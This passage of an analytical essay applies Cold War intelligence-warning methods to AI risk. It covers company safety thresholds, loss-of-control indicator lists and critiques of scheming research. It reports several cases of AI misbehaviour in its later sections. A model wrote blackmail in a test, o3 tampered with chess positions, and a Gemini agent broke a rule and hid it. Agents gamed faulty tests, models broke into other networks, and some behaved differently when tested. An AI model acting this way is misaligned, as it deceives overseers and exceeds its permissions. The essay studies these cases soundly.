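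The signs also don't arrive in a reliable order. Analysts once sorted them into long-range, intermediate and short-range preparations, but most lists had dropped these categories by the time she wrote. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May. One regiment reportedly drew its ammunition on 9 May and then pulled back. An analyst who treated issuing ammunition as a last-minute step would have raised a false alarm that spring, and might have had trouble getting people to listen in August.

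Grabo recommended keeping a chronology. The analyst enters each event under the date it happened, not the date it was reported, and includes anything their own side did that might explain the adversary's behaviour. If a KGB officer had kept one in autumn 1983 and included outside events as well, the Beirut bombing would have appeared just before the extra guards at American bases, suggesting a possible reason for the added security.

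She also told analysts to look for activities that exercises leave out. Real preparations for war, she wrote, include "activities rarely if ever observed in peacetime", whereas an exercise usually rehearses only part of the plan. The KGB's interest in blood could have become a good indicator if it had followed this principle. In January 2022 American officials said that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the Ukrainian border. Stored blood keeps for only about six weeks, and troops on an exercise need little of it. A delivery to field units is therefore much better evidence of an army's plans than the size of a country's blood banks.

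Her advice would not always have prevented over-reading. She wanted analysts to resist the most reassuring explanation of an odd event and to consider that scattered oddities might be connected. Her reason was that investigators had nearly always found afterwards that more of the information was relevant than people had thought. But her main examples were Korea, Suez, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and the 1973 Middle East war, all of which ended in an attack. In November 1983, an analyst following her advice would have connected Beirut, Grenada and Able Archer into one threatening pattern. However, she also reported that experienced warning analysts had often calmed alarms that began with rumours, because they knew the facts better than anyone else.

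### Heuer's matrix

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, turned the comparison of explanations into a procedure in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book on the psychology of intelligence work. Its central idea is "diagnosticity", or how well a piece of evidence separates one explanation from another, which is in effect the likelihood ratio without the numbers. *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025) describes Heuer's work as still widely influential.

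The analyst first lists the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who see things differently, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities alone. The analyst then lists the evidence and draws a matrix, with a column for each explanation and a row for each item. Taking one item at a time, the analyst marks which explanations it is consistent with, and sets aside items that fit them all. The preferred explanation is the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on one or two doubtful items, and writes down which future events would change it.

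The matrix below applies this to three signs that Soviet analysts could have considered in November 1983. "Political signalling" means NATO wanted to impress or intimidate Moscow without fighting. The ratings are illustrative, since no Soviet analyst is known to have drawn up such a table.

| Sign | Attack | Exercise | Political signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of American soldiers fly to Europe | Consistent: NATO would need them in the war that followed | Consistent: Reforger was a regular exercise | Consistent: a show of commitment |
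| Messages in new formats take NATO forces up to General Alert | Consistent | Consistent: staffs practise revised procedures | Somewhat inconsistent: a signal works better in public |
| President Reagan addresses the Japanese parliament on 11 November | Inconsistent: the KGB expected him in a shelter | Consistent | Consistent |

The airlift, the most visible of the three indicators, is consistent with every hypothesis and so has no diagnostic value. The alert messages count slightly against signalling but don't help to distinguish an attack from an exercise, which was the question that mattered. Only Reagan's speech counts against an attack. Heuer's rule is to prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, so the analyst should prefer the exercise, which has none.

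A suspicious officer could add a fourth column for an attack hidden behind a genuine exercise, with the president travelling to keep up appearances. All three signs fit that explanation, so the matrix can't rule it out, but the officer can use it to decide what to look for next. Nobody carries out the orders headquarters send in an exercise, whereas in a disguised attack crews must at some point load real weapons and missile submarines must leave port in unusual numbers. A KGB officer would therefore have learned more by sending an agent to watch an airfield than by having lighted windows at the Ministry of Defence counted again.

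Pherson Associates' *IALEIA Webinar Indicators Presentation* (2012), a set of training slides from an American consultancy, includes a similar test in its definition of an indicator. An indicator must be a set of events "whose joint occurrence would be very unlikely without" the thing the analyst fears. Much of the KGB's 1984 catalogue would not have met that standard.

### Do the methods work?

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested Heuer's technique on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to take a half-day class in the technique and then use it. The other half worked as they liked and took the class afterwards.

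Each analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. The analysts also received 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and languages, and the percentage of each tribe that shared each trait. If the traits are independent, the Conda tribe is the most likely answer under Bayes' rule, with a probability of 46 per cent.

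| Result | Trained in the technique | Untrained |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of how diagnostic the facts were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

(The totals vary because the researchers could not judge every answer.)

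Both groups were right only slightly more often than the one in four expected from guessing. The trained analysts paid more attention to diagnosticity, as Heuer wanted, but this did not improve their answers. They were also much less likely to use the base rates, which Heuer's steps do not mention. That omission could be serious in nuclear warning, where the base rate of attack is tiny.

The same researchers asked the analysts for the probability of each of the four tribes. The figures should have added up to 100 per cent, but their total averaged 177 per cent in the trained group and 154 in the other. The average error was 26 percentage points with the technique and 21 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. These results come from the same 50 people and task, so they are not a second, independent test.

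Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the technique's rule of counting just the evidence against each explanation, so the experiment tested the technique as analysts use it after a short class, which may not be how Heuer intended it. The task was also much simpler than real intelligence work, because analysts were given the four possible explanations and faced no deception. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. That is reasonable but not certain, because the technique is also meant to help people think of explanations they would have missed, and these analysts already had the full list.

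Simple arithmetic helped more. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four figures to add up to 100 per cent, the average error fell by 35 per cent. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 per cent, and averaging groups of three gave most of the benefit. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by about as much, so part of this gain came from smoothing out extreme answers. But averaging the analysts' figures also improved the ranking of the tribes, which averaging random numbers did not.

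The KGB could have done something similar with almost no extra effort by asking each officer who reported a sign how likely an attack was. Moscow would then have received the officers' doubts along with their observations.

Other tests of Heuer's technique are no more encouraging. Researchers have published at least six experiments, which together show little or no overall benefit, though parts of the procedure may help. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND Corporation report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes two early studies. In one, published in 2000, structured hypothesis testing made military analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment but had little effect in another. In the other, the Mitre Corporation found in 2004 that Heuer's technique reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for existing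 beliefs, but only in people with no intelligence background.

There is even less evidence on indicator lists themselves. Artner and colleagues count them among the four most common structured techniques in American intelligence, yet they found little or no evidence on whether any particular technique overcomes the errors it is meant to prevent. No known published experiment has tested whether analysts with an indicator list miss fewer attacks or raise fewer false alarms than analysts without one. Researchers could test this by giving both groups records from weeks before real attacks, mixed with records from weeks before large exercises, and comparing how well each group tells them apart.

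### Telling Moscow in advance

On 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that they ought to be told "no one here has any intention of doing anything like that". The National Security Archive published the entry. Such an assurance is weak evidence by itself, because a government planning an attack would say the same. Advance notice of an exercise is better evidence, because the other side can compare the notice with what happens.

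In March 1984 Herbert Meyer, vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, circulated a memorandum among the CIA's leaders. According to the National Security Archive, it indicates that some officials thought it wise to warn Moscow of future nuclear exercises. The released text is too heavily censored to show who proposed the warnings or how much they wanted to disclose. Colin Powell, then military assistant to the defence secretary, raised a related worry about another exercise, Night Train 84. He wrote that a worldwide nuclear exercise could show strength of purpose, but that others might see in it "an intent for use of nuclear weapons".

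NATO had already announced Able Archer, so a useful warning would have had to include more than the name and dates. NATO could have added that the alert phases were simulated and that the message formats had changed. It had reason to keep the formats secret, because an enemy who could recognise them would learn something about its real nuclear orders. But disclosing that the alerts were simulated would have carried little risk.

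Over the next five years, governments agreed on four measures that made military activity easier to interpret.

| Measure | What requires notice | Minimum notice | Would it have covered Able Archer 83? | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document (1986), signed by 35 states | Exercises and troop concentrations in Europe with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | No: it moved few troops | The Vienna Documents replaced it from 1990; Russia has largely stopped applying them since 2022 |
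| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (1987), in Washington and Moscow | Nothing new: they carry notices that other agreements require, and voluntary ones | Depends on the agreement | Not by obligation, but either side could have sent a voluntary notice | Still in use in November 2024 |
| Agreement on missile launches (1988), United States and Soviet Union | Every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | 24 hours | No: nobody launched a missile | Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to observe it |
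| Agreement on strategic exercises (1989), United States and Soviet Union | One major exercise a year that includes heavy bombers | 14 days | No: its bombers flew only on paper | No withdrawal known |

None of the four would have required notice of Able Archer, because it consisted mainly of messages and negotiators chose triggers that the other side could see or count, such as troops, tanks, bombers and missiles. The Stockholm Document would have covered Reforger, with its 40,000 troops, which would have answered much of Marshal Ustinov's complaint about NATO's autumn manoeuvres. But even for exercises of that size it mostly tightened an existing practice, since the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 already provided for 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops.

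Its greater innovation was to let a government that doubted another's compliance demand an inspection and send inspectors into the country within 36 hours. An attacker can easily send a false notice, but would find it much harder to convince visiting foreign officers that an army about to attack is only training.

Advance notice has been useful even in wartime. In October 2022, during the nuclear scare over Ukraine, Russia notified Washington before its annual nuclear exercise, Grom. Without that notice, American analysts would have had to work out what the missile launches meant. In November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The 1988 agreement did not cover missiles of that range, but Moscow still sent a warning through the risk reduction channel about half an hour before the launch. The warning helped show that the attack,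 though real, was not nuclear.

An attacker can also use notice as cover. Russia and Belarus announced a joint exercise in Belarus for 10 to 20 February 2022, and Russia said the numbers were too low to require formal notice under the Vienna Document. The troops stayed after the 20th, and on the 24th Russian forces invaded Ukraine from Belarus. Notification therefore reduces false alarms but can increase the risk of missing a real attack, especially if the watching side treats a notice as a reason to stop looking.

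But an announcement also commits the other side to dates, places and numbers. If troops stay in the field after the closing date, or far outnumber the announced figure, that is much stronger evidence of an attack than their arrival was. With such a schedule, Soviet analysts in 1983 would have expected the simulated alerts and known that the exercise was to end on 11 November, and they could have reserved their alarm for anything that continued on the 12th.

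## Which warnings about AI are judged by lists of indicators?

The companies that build the most capable AI models also decide in advance which signs should alarm them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that describes dangerous abilities a future model might have, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the company has said it will act. Legislators and researchers have listed signs that people are losing control of an AI system. Some strategists want governments to watch for signs that a rival country is about to build an overwhelmingly powerful AI system.

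### The three companies' frameworks

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from July, and that of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but in May OpenAI (2026) said it was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The companies began writing such frameworks voluntarily. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the British research institute GovAI.

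| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation; automated AI research and misaligned AI |
| What counts as a warning | A described ability, or a doubled pace of AI progress | "High" or "Critical" capability | "Critical capability levels", plus "tracked" levels in some areas |
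| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal review bodies |
| What follows | Safeguards, risk reports and sometimes outside review | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Security and release safeguards matched to the level |

Google DeepMind (2025) runs "early-warning evaluations" and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, praises the new tracked levels but criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. OpenAI and Anthropic also make the final decision themselves.

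### Safeguards for a danger nobody had confirmed

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called ASL-3, than any earlier model had needed. The company's policy at the time required these protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In one test, volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63 per cent on average, and those who had only the internet scored 25 per cent, according to Anthropic's technical report on the model. The difference is large, but someone with a good plan would still have much to do before having a weapon.

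Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. So it added classifiers, separate AI programs that block dangerous questions and answers, and tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

A rule like this makes misses rarer and false alarms more common, because the company has to act unless it has good evidence of safety. A false alarm here would have done modest harm. The classifiers might have blocked some harmless questions from biologists, and Anthropic could have removed the classifiers if later tests had cleared the model. It kept them, and in its current policy it promises to maintain or improve them.

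### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has a second threshold for AI that automates AI research. The fear is that such systems would speed up progress so much that the other dangers would arrive before anyone was ready. The company considers the threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
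- It observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to bring still faster progress.

Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of using it each triple in a normal year, for a 9-fold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company that achieves that in one year has doubled its rate. Anthropic compares the new rate with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

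Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to say that it was below the threshold. In February 2026 it admitted that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on the company's filings, reports that Anthropic estimated in August that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. According to SiliconANGLE, the company added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

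METR, a nonprofit in California that tests AI models, reviewed the unredacted August assessment. It used the private figures to calculate an acceleration factor of 1.97. With the baseline in Anthropic's example, that would be a gain of about 76-fold in a year, short of the 81-fold needed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, so even a definite crossing would have been an early warning and not a sign of immediate danger.

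METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and that METR also interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was a large part of the reason. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers, so readers cannot check the conclusion.

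On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerned the direction of the company's research rather than a single model. Zinner points out a good reason for using forecasts. Benchmark scores show that progress has sped up only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them may act too late. But Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, so outsiders cannot judge the forecast.

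### What followed the warning

Under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond to this threshold with ambitious security research, tests of whether its models behave as intended, and an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic must also seek an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers models past the threshold.

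The policy does not include an automatic pause. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 it replaced that promise, arguing that if one company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It kept a commitment to delay if it cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors.

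On 30 November Anthropic announced restrictions beyond those the policy lists for this threshold. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and this period could grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

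In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called these actions voluntary first steps towards legislation he would like to see, which would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. He did not present them as a consequence of crossing the threshold. The timing suggests a connection, but the company's leaders chose the response after the warning, whereas the original policy had tied a pause to the threshold in advance.

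### OpenAI's two decisions about Astra

OpenAI made its own "cannot rule out" decision on the evening of 6 August 2026. A few days of tests on Astra, a model it had not yet released, had indicated large advances in programming and cybersecurity. From these tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Roughly, a model at that level could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against such a model while the company is still developing it.

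On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

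Deception is not one of the three categories of capability that OpenAI tracks in its framework. A capability test measures what a model could do if it tried, whereas an alignment test samples what it tends to do. The alignment test is closer to the question of intention that Soviet analysts faced. But OpenAI could run its test again, change the model and compare the results. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If the company had shelved the model by mistake, it would have lost time and sales.

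### Thresholds in law

In the European Union, a developer's own thresholds have legal consequences. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they meet these duties. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, but they must send their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. The act's duties apply even to developers who don't sign, and the act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

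The code also lists incidents that companies must report. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious security breach, which includes a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. A California law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life.

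Several members of the US Congress have proposed rules of their own, with very different triggers:

- **The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act**, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy evaluate the risk of loss of control. The definition includes a system that acts against instructions, exceeds its intended scope, changes its safety constraints without permission or resists shutdown.
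- **A House bill of July 2026** would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. Its sponsors unveiled it while a hack involving OpenAI was in the news. A kill switch is only a response, so officials would still need a rule for when to use it.
- **A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders** would halt advanced AI development for a time. It does not depend on an indicator, because the pause would apply whatever the tests showed.

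In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) describes the last two as part of a "global panic" over AI and argues that the military's use of AI is the more pressing danger. By early December there were also three larger proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to the AI policy publication Transformer. All three would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Congress has not passed any of these bills.

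### Lists of signs that people are losing control

The lists of warning signs for loss of control have no legal force. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND Corporation report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) named deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication as abilities that could help a model escape human oversight. They found no clear consensus on which signs were best, and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depended mainly on developers' own tests, and a model may behave differently in a test. They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition and criteria, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents.

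*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, directly adopts the intelligence method, including Cynthia Grabo's distinction between indicators and indications. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals a model learned by mistake in training, and gradual drift in behaviour. Its warning levels depend on where and how often these appear.

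| Level | What observers would see |
|---:|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several studies that find the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in ordinary use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down, corrections fail and the harm is large |

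By February 2026 all seven indicators had already appeared in experiments, academic research or ordinary use, so the world was past level 0. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also wrote that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist". In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A*, they say they hope the levels will help policymakers know when to intervene. They left specific measures to later publications, and the levels do not bind any government or company.

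*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, grades a loss of control by how severe and how lasting it is. It also recommends limits on where a system operates, what it is able to do there and what it has permission to do. An operator can set these limits without first detecting a problem, so they still help if the warning signs fail.

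China would fit AI emergencies into a system it already uses for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics. The system has four phases: prevention, surveillance and warning, response, and recovery. The country's cybersecurity standards committee has adopted it for AI, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

### When one state watches another

The closest parallel to RYAN is a proposal under which governments would judge a rival's AI projects from outside and might attack them. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that the first country to build superintelligent AI might dominate all others, or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, so rivals would have good reason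 to stop that country from building it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, others would sabotage it. They could begin with spying and covert interference, such as corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. If every government expected this response, none should make such a bid.

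The most important sign to watch for would be AI systems carrying out AI research with little or no human help, which is close to what Anthropic's second threshold is meant to catch. A foreign government would have to infer this from things such as these:

- purchases of advanced chips, and the size and power use of data centres
- what unreleased models can do, and how much research they perform
- sudden secrecy, or tighter security at a leading laboratory
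- whether a large project is meant for ordinary business or for strategic dominance

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that states could not observe one another's progress reliably enough for this to work. He argued that chips and data centres are poor guides to capability because a better algorithm can achieve more with the same hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently surprised many Western observers with a model that needed relatively little computing power. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report, or from a laboratory that nobody was watching. A government could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also doubted the proposed line, because deterrence requires both sides to recognise when someone is about to cross it.

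Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied later that year. They argued that states do not need a perfect view of each other, because AI companies are poorly protected against foreign intelligence services and a serious bid for superintelligence would need more chips than a government could easily hide. They also thought that deterrence can work when the line is somewhat blurred, and that the alternatives were worse. The original proposal already included ways to reduce mistakes, such as inspections and a clearer distinction between destabilising and acceptable projects.

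The reply is more convincing about whether a large project exists than about what it is for. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Spies inside the company might find out. But METR had Anthropic's cooperation, its internal data and interviews with its staff, and still could not say with confidence whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold in July. A hostile intelligence service would probably know less, and might have to advise its government on whether to attack.

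## How far does the lesson of 1983 hold for warnings about AI?

Much of the evidence that people might lose control of AI comes from experiments on "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers were over-reading these experiments. The twelve of them all worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and they took the danger seriously. They compared research on scheming with the attempt in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language, which had gone wrong.

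### The ape-language comparison

KGB headquarters told RYAN's officers what to find and then treated their reports as new information. Research on ape language had a similar flaw. A chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs of American Sign Language, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. It looked like a phrase she had invented, but she might just have signed for the water and then for the bird. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In his most famous "sentence", which was 16 signs long, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. Terrace suspected Nim had only learned that signing more brought food sooner.

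Summerfield and colleagues complained that research on AI scheming relied on anecdotes, often had no control condition, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described results in words that assumed intentions. In their best-known example, OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retold the story often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

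The missing controls matter more. In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly and presented its compliance as a warning that models can hide their abilities. A model that simply follows instructions would have done the same, so the result has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of scheming. In another, Anthropic gave a model a goal, an email revealing an employee's affair and no easy way to reach the goal except blackmail. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that much of the alarm over such studies comes from their sinister plots. They point out that nobody would call a model a threat to humanity if conflicting instructions made it waver between recommending two desserts.

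The criticism by Summerfield and colleagues does not invalidate every result. Researchers had models play chess against a strong program and counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, though the simpler explanation is that the models played badly. But OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that "often" fairly describes how frequently it did so.

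### Replies to the critique

Summerfield and colleagues answered several objections in advance and conceded one. They accepted that AI models, unlike chimpanzees, improve every few months, so researchers sometimes have good reason to publish early and without every control. A claim with too little evidence behind it in 2025 may still be true of a later model.

Another objection is that a model capable of scheming is dangerous whether or not it tends to scheme. The critics replied that this is a lesser danger, because people can tell an obedient model what to do. That is right about loss of control but less reassuring about misuse, because criminals can also tell an obedient model what to do. The critique therefore applies less to the companies' capability thresholds than to the lists of signs for loss of control, many of which describe what a model tends to do.

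Some later work tries to separate the possible motives. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* examines models that get credit for a task in a way its setter did not intend. The researchers found that the model DeepSeek v4 Pro did this more or less depending on what it had been led to believe about oversight, the grader's ability and points for partial success. They concluded that neither a crude habit nor instruction-following was enough to explain the behaviour. They changed conditions to see whether the behaviour changed too, which is the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues had found missing.

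*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* answers the complaint about contrived plots by describing an agent that was built from an official Google tutorial and that nobody was trying to trick. After a tool returned an unexpected response, the model broke an explicit rule and hid this from the user, although its written reasoning had mentioned a way to comply. But the paper's claim that the model broke the rule "deliberately" relies heavily on that reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues regard such reasoning as suggestive but not a reliable record of how a model reaches its answer.

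The critique was largely fair to the research of its time but applies less to experiments with proper controls. It did not rule out scheming by models, just as the absence of an American attack plan in 1983 did not mean that surprise attacks never happen.

### Tests and exercises

A test that tempts a model to misbehave resembles Able Archer. In both, somebody writes a script in which the feared act makes sense, and the participants carry out that act. NATO's staff did send requests to use nuclear weapons during the exercise, and Anthropic's model did write a blackmail message during its test. An observer cannot tell from either act alone what NATO or the model would do outside the script.

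NATO's officers knew that they were in an exercise, while the Soviet listeners had to work it out. An AI test reverses this, because the observers know it is a test and the model is not supposed to. If the model realizes it is being tested, it may behave better than usual, which could produce a false negative. It may also behave badly because the scenario seems to call for a villain, which could produce a false positive. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster on stage without being likely to hurt anyone at home.

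Critics of one study doubt that models "know" when someone is testing them. In the study, researchers showed models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models were good at this, but a program that can tell indoor from outdoor photographs does not therefore know whether its own computer is indoors. Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of its foundation, thinks the problem already exists. He said in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that systems "can become aware that they are being tested" and were adjusting their behaviour to what they believed an evaluator wanted (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

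A test misleads evaluators whenever the model responds to cues in the test that are absent from ordinary use. Evaluators can look for this by changing the cues, without first settling why the model responds to them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers both evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

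AI tests can also have real effects, unlike NATO's simulated strikes. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their software had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal testing. Biddle compares this to a guided missile that veers off course, and objects to those who inferred that the models had bad intentions. But even if the incidents are weak evidence of bad intentions, they are strong evidence of danger because the breaches were real.

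### Many incidents, one cause

Ten signs with a single cause are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested how one cheat can lead to many others. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest solution would fail that test, and an agent could pass it only by writing code to fit the wrong answer, which its instructions forbade. In many of the experiments, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier work, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected.

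| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---:|
| Nothing, because they worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| In networks of 256 agents: no neighbour cheating | 2% |
| In networks of 256 agents: at least one neighbour cheating | 44% |

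In the networks, Vaid placed one agent that cheated in every round among 64 honest ones. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11 per cent of the agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 per cent did. A developer who logged every case as a separate incident would have counted dozens, most of which began with one agent and one faulty test. Those cases would be far weaker evidence about how often these models cheat unprompted than the same number from agents that had never seen each other's work.

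The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels rise as incidents in ordinary use multiply and form a pattern. An outbreak like Vaid's could turn isolated incidents into widespread ones within an afternoon. Before raising the level, analysts would need to check whether the agents had shared a record, a set of instructions or a broken test. In one experiment, the common cause was a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive the sentence.

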